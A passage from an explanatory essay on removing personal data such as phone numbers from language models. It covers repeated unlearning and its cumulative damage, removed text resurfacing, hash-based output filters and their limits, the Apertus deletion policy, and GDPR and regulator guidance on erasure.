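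There are more encouraging results. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) removed 400 TOFU examples in five rounds of 80, and its method, DareU, stayed close to retraining on the removed text in every round while keeping reasonable performance on the rest. But five rounds are still few. *SoK* notes that users are likely to send far more than 20 requests and that each one often costs over 3 per cent of a model's ability. If every removal took 3 per cent of whatever ability was left, the share remaining after $n$ removals would be

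$$0.97^n$$

or 54 per cent after 20 requests and 5 per cent after 100. The better methods lose far less than that per request. Even so, a loss too small to notice in a single test can ruin a model that goes through 1,200 removals a year.

### Why later removals do more damage

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared removals made one after another with the same removals made separately, each from a fresh copy of the model. The researchers adjusted the separate removals to produce about the same amount of forgetting. Successive removals still did more damage, and the gap grew as more removals were made.

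Their explanation is that requests resemble each other, so earlier removals may already have made some of a new request's text less probable. Running the full procedure again then lowers the probability of that text too far and impairs the model's use of ordinary language. Xu and colleagues describe the same process at the level of tokens. Words that many requests share become less probable with each removal, until the model can hardly use them.

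This may also explain why the GPT-Neo models performed so well after four batches of removals. Jang and colleagues stopped each batch as soon as the model passed their forgetting test, so later batches, which were already partly forgotten, received only a few updates. A method that runs for a fixed number of passes would keep updating the model after that point. If so, the stopping rule matters more than the number of batches.

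Phone numbers all use the digits 0 to 9 and follow phrases such as "call me on", so a long series of removals could gradually make a model worse at writing numbers in general. Llama's arithmetic score fell slightly after unlearning invented social security numbers. This may be an early sign of the problem, although nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

Belieni and colleagues try to keep removals from interfering with each other. After each request, their method stores the main patterns of numbers that the forgotten text produced at the input to each layer. If the columns of $V$ hold those patterns and $G$ is the next update to the layer's weights, the method applies

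$$\tilde{G} = G\,(I - VV^{\top})$$

instead of $G$. For any input $x$ made up of the stored patterns, $\tilde{G}x = 0$, so the new update doesn't change how the layer responds to text that earlier requests removed. That text can neither return nor become even less probable. In practice the protection is only approximate, because the method stores a compressed set of patterns and the training program adjusts the update afterwards.

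The method can also handle only a limited number of requests. In the experiments, each request could use up to 256 directions per layer. A layer with 2,048 inputs has 2,048 directions, so eight requests at that maximum would use them all, and the developer could no longer change the layer. A layer with 8,192 inputs could handle 32 such requests. Compressing the patterns further leaves room for more requests but weakens the protection.

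Handling requests in batches reduces the number of edits. *ICCU* (2026) treats this as normal practice, on the grounds that updating a model for each request is impractical. A developer who edits monthly makes 12 edits a year instead of 1,200. If each edit removed 3 per cent of the model's remaining ability, the model would still lose 31 per cent in a year. Batching also brings back some of the delay that cheap edits were supposed to avoid.

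### Does removed text come back?

A removal also has to last through the changes people normally make to a model. Customers fine-tune it on their own documents, and users compress it to fit on smaller machines. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, for example, shrinks a 70-billion-weight model from 140 to 35 gigabytes. Neither fine-tuning nor compression gives the model the removed text again, so neither should bring it back.

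Removals sometimes last, and they can sometimes be repeated. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) describes how removed knowledge can resurface when a model trains on unrelated data. Since every removal involves more training, a later request can undo an earlier one. The researchers removed four topics in turn from models with 3 to 9 billion weights, and their best method still removed them effectively. It lowered scores on the kept material closest to those topics by 2.7 to 9.4 per cent.

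In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) analysed about 400 models that had gone through unlearning. When trained on the removed text again, many of them relearned it faster than a model that had never trained on it. This means they had kept some trace of the text, even if they no longer wrote it out.

Whether compression undoes a removal depends on how the removal is measured. Dorna and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and others in which a model passed a privacy test after unlearning but failed it once compressed. In their own experiments with 4-bit weights, the models' answers became barely more similar to the removed ones. But the models often assigned the removed text a higher probability, and attacks that detect whether a model trained on that text often succeeded more. Compression may undo a removal because it rounds each weight to one of a few values, which can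 erase a small change made during unlearning.

Rephrasing the prompt can also reveal text that seemed to be gone. Doshi and Stickland, whom Dorna and colleagues cite, found that paraphrasing questions could raise the scores of "unlearned" models tenfold. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports how two methods handled a series of 20 removal requests. NPO prevented leaks but made the model unusable after the first few requests. RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representation of a topic, kept the model's usefulness at about 75 per cent, but nearly 40 per cent of the removed information still leaked in response to indirect questions.

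Xu and colleagues argue that large changes to the weights make a model collapse, while changes that are too small leave the removed text recoverable. The methods that best keep a model working through hundreds of requests, by changing its weights only slightly, may therefore produce the removals that are easiest to undo. FIT seems to avoid both problems fairly well. After compression, and after fine-tuning on a mixture of kept and unrelated text, it matched a model never trained on the removed text more closely than any other method tested. With some other kinds of fine-tuning data, it was only competitive with the other methods.

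Retraining avoids this problem if the filter found every copy, because compression and unrelated fine-tuning can't restore text the new model was never trained on.

### Similar texts and unusual records

Leftover copies also make edits less effective. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models with 1 to 3 billion weights on questions and answers, each with 50 paraphrases. They then removed one version but not its paraphrases. With most of the eight methods they tried, the models could still answer the paraphrased questions, and they answered the removed question better than models trained without paraphrases of it.

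Retraining did no better in the team's experiments on images. When the researchers retrained a model without a picture but left similar ones in the data, they could still reconstruct something close to the removed picture from the model. They didn't retrain any language models, but the result fits the earlier finding that a retrained language model can complete deleted text when near-copies remain in its training data.

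The researchers conclude that most methods remove samples without removing their influence, and so don't meet the definition of unlearning. That stretches the definition, because a model retrained without a page isn't influenced by that page, even if it learned the same thing elsewhere. But their point still holds in practice. If the developer makes the model forget the woman's number as it appears in the business directory, the model may still arrive at it through the newsletter and the forum post.

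Removal also works better on some records than on others. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, studied phone numbers in the Enron emails, where Houston's area code, 713, occurs 135,307 times and Allentown's, 484, occurs once. Testers who choose emails at random will almost never test removal on a number with such a rare area code.

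The team therefore took a random set of emails to remove, changed only their area codes, to 484, and repeated the training and unlearning. Leakage here means how much better an attacker could recognise the removed emails as training data from the model than from one retrained without them. In GPT-2, gradient ascent roughly halved leakage, from 0.190 to 0.089 for the original emails and from 0.283 to 0.140 for those with the rare code. After unlearning, the emails with the rare code still leaked 57 per cent more than the originals.

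Leakage was at least 20 per cent higher for rare records in most combinations of method, attack, dataset and model. In one exception, gradient ascent on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 made the ordinary emails so improbable that they stood out more than the rare ones. The results show that a good average can hide a poor result for the person who requested the removal, although the attacks only detect training data and don't test whether anyone could recover a phone number. Jang and colleagues' batch averages have the same weakness.

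### Is it enough to stop the output?

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Cooper and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" to mean both removing information from a model's weights and keeping it out of the model's output. Achieving one goal doesn't guarantee the other. A model may stop writing a phone number that its weights still encode, and a model retrained without a text may still produce something very similar.

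The MUSE experiments show how far apart the two goals can be. Lee and colleagues tested whether an attack could tell removed news articles from similar articles that the model had never seen. They compared the attack's accuracy score, AUC, with its score on a retrained model:

$$\text{privacy leakage} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

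The ideal score is zero. The original model scored −99.8 per cent, meaning that the attack identified the articles as training data almost perfectly. After NPO with a KL term, the score was still −95.8, although the model copied less than half as much of the articles as before. When ordinary training on kept text replaced the KL term, NPO almost eliminated copying but scored +105.8, because the articles had become so improbable that they stood out for the opposite reason. Plain gradient ascent came closest to zero, at 5.2, but made the model useless.

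Whether this matters depends on what the person wants to hide. The woman's number was on four public web pages, so proof that a developer had collected one of them would hardly hurt her. But if a patient's notes were used to train a model that diagnoses one disease, the same kind of proof would reveal the patient's illness.

Preventing disclosure may therefore be a reasonable goal. Jang and colleagues' forgetting test reflects this goal, because it doesn't measure what remains in the weights. If the woman only wants strangers to stop getting her number from a chatbot, a removal that reliably stops them gives her what she asked for. The argument is strongest for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, where outsiders can't compress the weights or retrain them freely, and much weaker for a model that anyone can download.

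### The cost of checking

With either goal, the developer has to check that the edit worked, and a poor test can make a failed removal look successful. Dorna and colleagues evaluated 12 tests. They trained 30 small models on facts about invented authors and 30 on similar data without those facts, then measured how well each test could tell the two groups apart. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They also measured how consistent each test's results stayed when they compressed the unlearned models or trained them on the text again. The overall score combines all three results.

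| Test | Tells the groups apart | Holds up after compression | Holds up after relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength (how little of the text the model needs to complete the rest) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation (share of tokens predicted correctly) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio (probability of right answers against wrong ones) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
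| Probability of the removed text | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Word overlap with the true answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Attack based on the model's loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Word overlap, which many studies rely on, was among the weaker tests for distinguishing the groups, partly because a response can share many words with the correct answer without containing the fact being tested. The two most reliable tests resemble those used by Jang and colleagues, and one of them, exact memorisation, is essentially their memorisation accuracy. This supports their choice of measures, though not their thresholds. The comparison used only one model, with 1 billion weights, and questions about invented authors, so the ranking might differ for phone numbers in a larger model.

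Even when tests are reliable, the ranking of unlearning methods can depend on how researchers combine the scores. Dorna and colleagues gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials and combined scores for memorisation, privacy and usefulness. SimNPO came first, and gradient ascent with retained data came last because it removed too much from the model. A different way of combining the scores produced a very different order.

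Repeated removal also multiplies the checking. Because a later edit can bring back earlier text, the developer has to test all the previous removals again after every change. If 1,200 requests a year each cover one sequence and the developer handles them one at a time, that makes

$$1 + 2 + \dots + 1{,}200 = 720{,}600$$

checks in the first year. By the earlier estimate for a model the size of Apertus, measuring extraction likelihood costs about half a cent per sequence. The checks would therefore cost about $3,600 in computing, against about $2 for the edits. With monthly batches, there would be 7,800 checks, costing about $39.

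Those sums cover only one kind of prompt and one version of the model. Testing paraphrases, repeated sampling, and compressed or fine-tuned copies of the model could raise them a hundredfold or more. The developer also has to test the model's general abilities after every change, and someone has to review the failures. Rechecking also requires the removed texts, so the developer must keep a file of the phone numbers that people asked it to delete.

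All of this still costs little compared with pretraining, provided the developer tests only what the model discloses. Testing whether the edited model matches a retrained one requires a retrained model, which is why Dorna and colleagues left privacy measures out of their tuning. Researchers can afford to retrain when the text entered through a small fine-tuning set. For the woman's four pages in the Apertus pretraining data, retraining would mean paying for the $11 million run that the edit was supposed to avoid.

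## What do developers and regulators do between training runs?

Someone who asks an AI developer for erasure today is unlikely to get a retrained or edited model. Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, writes in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* that privacy teams usually delete the source data wherever the company stores it and exclude the person from future training runs, fine-tuning jobs and feedback data, but don't retrain models that have already learned from the data. *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, reports that most of the developers and industry bodies it heard from called retraining impractical or technically unfeasible and proposed to handle erasure mainly with output filters.

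Deleting the woman's phone number and excluding it from training data will help her only once a new model, trained from random weights, replaces the current one. Until then, only the filter can keep users from seeing her number.

### How an output filter matches text

An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. The simplest kind compares the answer with a list of blocked items. A hash function lets the developer share that list without writing the items out. It turns any text into a fixed-length number, and the same text always gives the same number. The only practical way to recover the text from its number is to guess texts and hash each one.

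Suppose the woman's number is 212 555 0142. The developer removes the spaces, hashes the ten digits and adds the result to a list $B$. For each stretch $w$ of an answer that could be a listed item, the filter cleans the text in the same way, applies the hash function $h$ and blocks the answer if

$$h(\text{clean}(w)) \in B$$

The filter only has to test runs of ten digits to find phone numbers, but for names and addresses it has to test word sequences of different lengths. A 500-word answer contains 4,955 sequences of one to ten words, which an ordinary processor can hash in milliseconds. A developer can therefore add a number to the list the same day, at almost no cost and without affecting the model's abilities.

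The filter can't match nearly identical texts, because changing a single character produces a completely different hash. How much it catches depends on the cleaning step.

| What the model writes | Hashed as written | Hashed after removing everything except digits |
|---|---|---|
| 2125550142 | Blocked | Blocked |
| 212-555-0142 | Missed | Blocked |
| +1 (212) 555-0142 | Missed | Blocked, if the filter tests every run of ten digits |
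| 212 555 zero one four two | Missed | Missed |
| 2410555212 (the number backwards) | Missed | Missed |

A more thorough cleaning step could convert number words into digits, but a user could still ask for the number backwards, or for half of it in one answer and half in the next. The filter could also miss the number when no one is trying to evade it, because the woman's friend spelled half the digits as words in the forum thread and the model may have learned the number in that form.

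The filter can also block too much. If the Dallas subscriber with the number 214 748 3647 asked for its removal, the filter would also block programming answers that mention 2147483647, the largest value of a signed 32-bit integer.

Hashing doesn't hide a phone number well either. There are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, and a single graphics card can compute a billion hashes a second, so it could try them all in ten seconds. Anyone who downloaded the file could recover the numbers of the people who had asked for privacy. A secret key would prevent this on the developer's own servers, but people who run the model themselves would need the key to use the filter. A deliberately slow hash function would help more. If each hash took a tenth of a second, one processor would need about 32 years to try every number, though a thousand processors would need only 12 days.

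Even a secret list can leak through the filter's behaviour. Someone could type in a number, ask the model to repeat it and see whether the answer is blocked. The French data protection authority, CNIL, similarly warns in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that blocking could change the pattern of outputs enough to identify people who objected. It therefore prefers general rules to a blacklist. A general rule detects and replaces any personal data of a given kind, unless producing such data is the purpose of the system. Such rules protect people who never made a request and require no list of those who did. But they would also hide the business listing that the woman wants customers to find.

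All these filters are part of the software around the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. In *Models in the dark*, Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) point out that filters don't erase anything from the model and that people have found ways around them. They see little role for filters in erasure beyond emergency use.

### What happened to the Apertus filter?

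Apertus is a well-documented example because its developers publish their data policies along with the weights. Their first safeguard is to filter the data before training. Website owners can list the crawlers they want to keep out in a file called robots.txt. According to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the team removed the pages of websites that blocked at least one common AI crawler in January 2025, along with older copies of those pages from crawls going back to 2013.

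But only a website's owner can opt out, so the woman can't do it for her choir, the two directories or the forum. If three of the four block AI crawlers, her number can still enter the data through the fourth. The team also reused the January 2025 list for version 1.5, whose newest data dates from April 2026. A site that first blocked AI crawlers in mid-2025 isn't on that list, so older copies of its pages may have stayed in the data.

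The token-skipping method already mentioned gives a phone number less protection than it gives a long passage. On average, training skips the prediction of one token in 50. If the woman's number takes up ten tokens, the chance that training skips none of them is

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

so in about four cases out of five the model trains on the whole number.

The developers planned an output filter for deletion requests that arrive after training. In the use policy for the first version, the Swiss National AI Institute promised to regularly provide a file of hash values reflecting the deletion requests it had received. Under the policy, users are independently responsible for the personal data the model produces, so applying the filter was up to them. On the model card, the page that accompanies the weights, Hernández-Cano and colleagues strongly advised users to download the filter and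 apply it every six months. In July 2026, about ten months after the model's release, the card still stated that no filter was available.

Version 1.5 also came out that month without a filter. Its model card, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, no longer mentions a future filter. The team has now committed to handling deletion requests by updating the filters on its training data and releasing new weights at least twice a year. It advises users to replace their copy every six months.

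For an open model this is probably the better plan, since users can ignore a filter and would have to keep updating it. But version 1.5 continued training from the first version's weights, so it can't be relied on to remove a number memorised in them. The team also used the same personal-data filter for both versions, so any updates prompted by deletion requests will presumably have to wait for a later release. The first six months end in mid-January 2027, and the Swiss AI Initiative's project site still listed version 1.5 as current in November 2026.

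Between training runs, anyone whose number is in the weights depends on individual users of the model to filter it out. In their announcement of Apertus 1.5, the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre mention a canton that built an in-house translation service on Apertus and a Basel news outlet that uses it in its newsroom. Each would have to install its own filter, and neither is likely to know whose data to block.

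### What large companies agree to before training

Larger companies mostly offer people a way to keep their data out of training. LinkedIn planned to begin using personal data for AI training in early November 2025. The Data Protection Commission (DPC), the Irish regulator that supervises many technology companies for the whole EU, reviewed the plans first and found several risks. According to the Open Legal Blog Archive's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI training* (2025), LinkedIn then reduced the personal data it would use, excluded users under 18 and added filters for sensitive information. It also gave users clearer notices and an opt-out setting. The DPC required LinkedIn to report within five months on how well these measures worked.

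The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, describes this kind of supervision between 2021 and 2025. Companies take part voluntarily, separately from any formal inquiry, and the aim is to change a product before it reaches the European market. This suits language models well because the regulator gets involved while leaving data out is still cheap, but it helps less if someone discovers a leak after launch.

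A regulator that acts early enough can keep sensitive text out of training. On 4 December 2026, the DPC (2026) announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that their AI agents could access, after it told them that such training would break the GDPR. It also reminded people that they can opt out of AI training.

### What the law requires

Developers must comply with legislation and with any order an authority issues in their particular case. In the EU, the main provision is Article 17 of the GDPR, which in certain cases gives people the right to have their personal data erased without undue delay. For example, the right applies when an organisation has processed the data unlawfully, and it can apply when the person objects to the processing and the organisation has no compelling reason to continue.

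The organisation must respond within one month. It can extend this by two months if requests are complex or numerous, provided it tells the person. About half of the people would wait longer than the three-month maximum for a corrected model on the quarterly schedule described earlier. Monthly runs would meet the limit but cost three times as much.

Under Article 19, the organisation must also tell everyone it gave the data to about an erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If it made the data public, it must take reasonable steps to inform others who are using it. For an open model, this could mean contacting everybody who downloaded the weights. Graßhoff and colleagues use the term "models in the dark" for untraceable versions that other people have built from a model. These may keep producing the text after a person has sent a valid erasure request to one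 company.

Section 1798.105 of California's Civil Code also gives consumers the right to ask businesses to delete personal information those businesses have collected. *Forget Me Not?*, by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, observes that lawmakers wrote privacy laws of this kind with databases in mind, where deleting a record is straightforward. The paper treats unlearning as a partial remedy and recommends exact removal for legally significant requests and lighter filters for everyday safety.

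The GDPR has no special rule for model weights. Article 17 applies to them only if they contain personal data, and developers have to rely on regulators' interpretations of whether they do.

### What regulators advise

The most authoritative interpretation comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. In *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), the EDPB accepts that a model can retain personal data from its training text even if nobody designed it to. The national authorities use the opinion as guidance and decide each case themselves.

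It lists several measures that resemble what developers already do. A developer could wait between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object first. The developer could also offer an unconditional opt-out, or let people report text that the model has memorised, along with the prompts that reveal it. Once the model is in use, output filters and techniques that suppress personal data after training can also help.

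When an authority weighs a developer's interest in training against people's rights, these measures count in the developer's favour. But the EDPB distinguishes them from what the GDPR already requires, so a filter may help to justify the training in general without satisfying the woman's request for erasure.

If the training itself was unlawful, an authority can also impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, it can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, as long as this is proportionate. In judging proportionality, the authority may consider whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining. An $11 million retraining run would then cost less than losing the model.

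The EDPB's *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (2025), an expert report, describes deleting the model and retraining it on the remaining data as an effective way to implement the right to erasure. CNIL considers retraining the most effective method, but its January 2026 guidance makes more allowance for cost. Under the guidance, developers may retrain periodically and handle many requests together. If they can't retrain in time, they can use filters until the next run. They should then give users the new version and, if necessary, require them by contract to install it.

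CNIL also accepts that retraining can be disproportionate, and gives two examples. In the first, a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model that correctly describes public figures' roles, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is very expensive. In the second, a model for insurers reveals the financial settlement of a customer's claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. The woman's case is closer to the second, since she is a private person and the leak is specific to her, though a number in a public directory is less sensitive than an insurance settlement.

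She would also have to help the developer find her number. CNIL suggests a developer can ask for the web addresses of the pages concerned, or for prompts that make the model produce the data. If the developer can show that it cannot identify her data in the model, it may not have to act. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of this exception would give developers a dangerous loophole. The extraction experiments described earlier support their concern, because a developer that tries only a few prompts may fail to find text the model has memorised.

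The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) is the newest text and has the least authority, because it is a draft on which the EDPB invited comments until 30 October 2026. It lists measures against memorisation and regurgitation (the reproduction of training data) among the safeguards developers can use to reduce the risks of scraping.

### Does erasure have to reach the model?

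Kota argues that excluding a person's data from future training runs is enough if the original training was lawful, only one person is asking, and tests show that the model hasn't memorised or leaked the data. Retraining would then do little for that person's privacy, because one record's influence is spread across billions of weights. A company can also guarantee and audit exclusion today, whereas unlearning is not yet reliable enough for legal compliance. If any of these conditions fails, Kota would reconsider a planned refresh of the model.

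The argument is persuasive for people whose data meets the third condition, which is probably most people. It doesn't cover a model that outputs the woman's phone number, because that model has memorised the number, however many weights encode it. Even where the argument applies, it depends on good tests and on a complete search for copies of the data, which retraining also requires.

Some lawyers and researchers argue from the wording of the law that erasure must reach the model. Juliussen and others, quoted by Graßhoff and colleagues, argue that Article 17 provides a legal basis for requesting full retraining, since no other method comes with a proven guarantee. Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft scraping guidelines, objects to treating filters as a reduction in harm when the data stays in the weights. It contrasts models with search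 engines, which can remove a result for one person on request, in a way others can check.

That objection is strong for open weights but overstated for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, where a working filter reduces the chance that a stranger gets the woman's number. A different weakness in Juliussen and colleagues' argument is that the guarantee doesn't cover copies that nobody listed. Kolpakov notes in *The AI right to unlearn* that experts don't yet agree on what counts as successful erasure from a model.

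CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) concludes that erasure can't work as an after-the-fact remedy and that developers must build it into the model's design. Removable experts and sharded training are attempts to do so, but they don't help people whose data is already in a model built without them.

Kota acknowledges that no enforcement case has tested the exclusion approach. Regulators do, however, enforce the right to erasure in general. In 2025, 32 European authorities checked how organisations comply with it, and Matheson's *EDPB Publishes CEF Report on the Right to Erasure* reports that nine of them opened or continued formal investigations. A company that relies on exclusion alone therefore takes a legal risk that nobody can yet estimate well.

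The risk may grow as removal methods improve. CNIL warns that developers may later have to grant requests they can refuse now. It accepts refusals partly because retraining is expensive, but targeted edits cost cents or dollars in published tests. A developer that refused the woman's request could hardly claim that trying such an edit was too expensive, though it could still argue that these edits are unreliable or damage the model.
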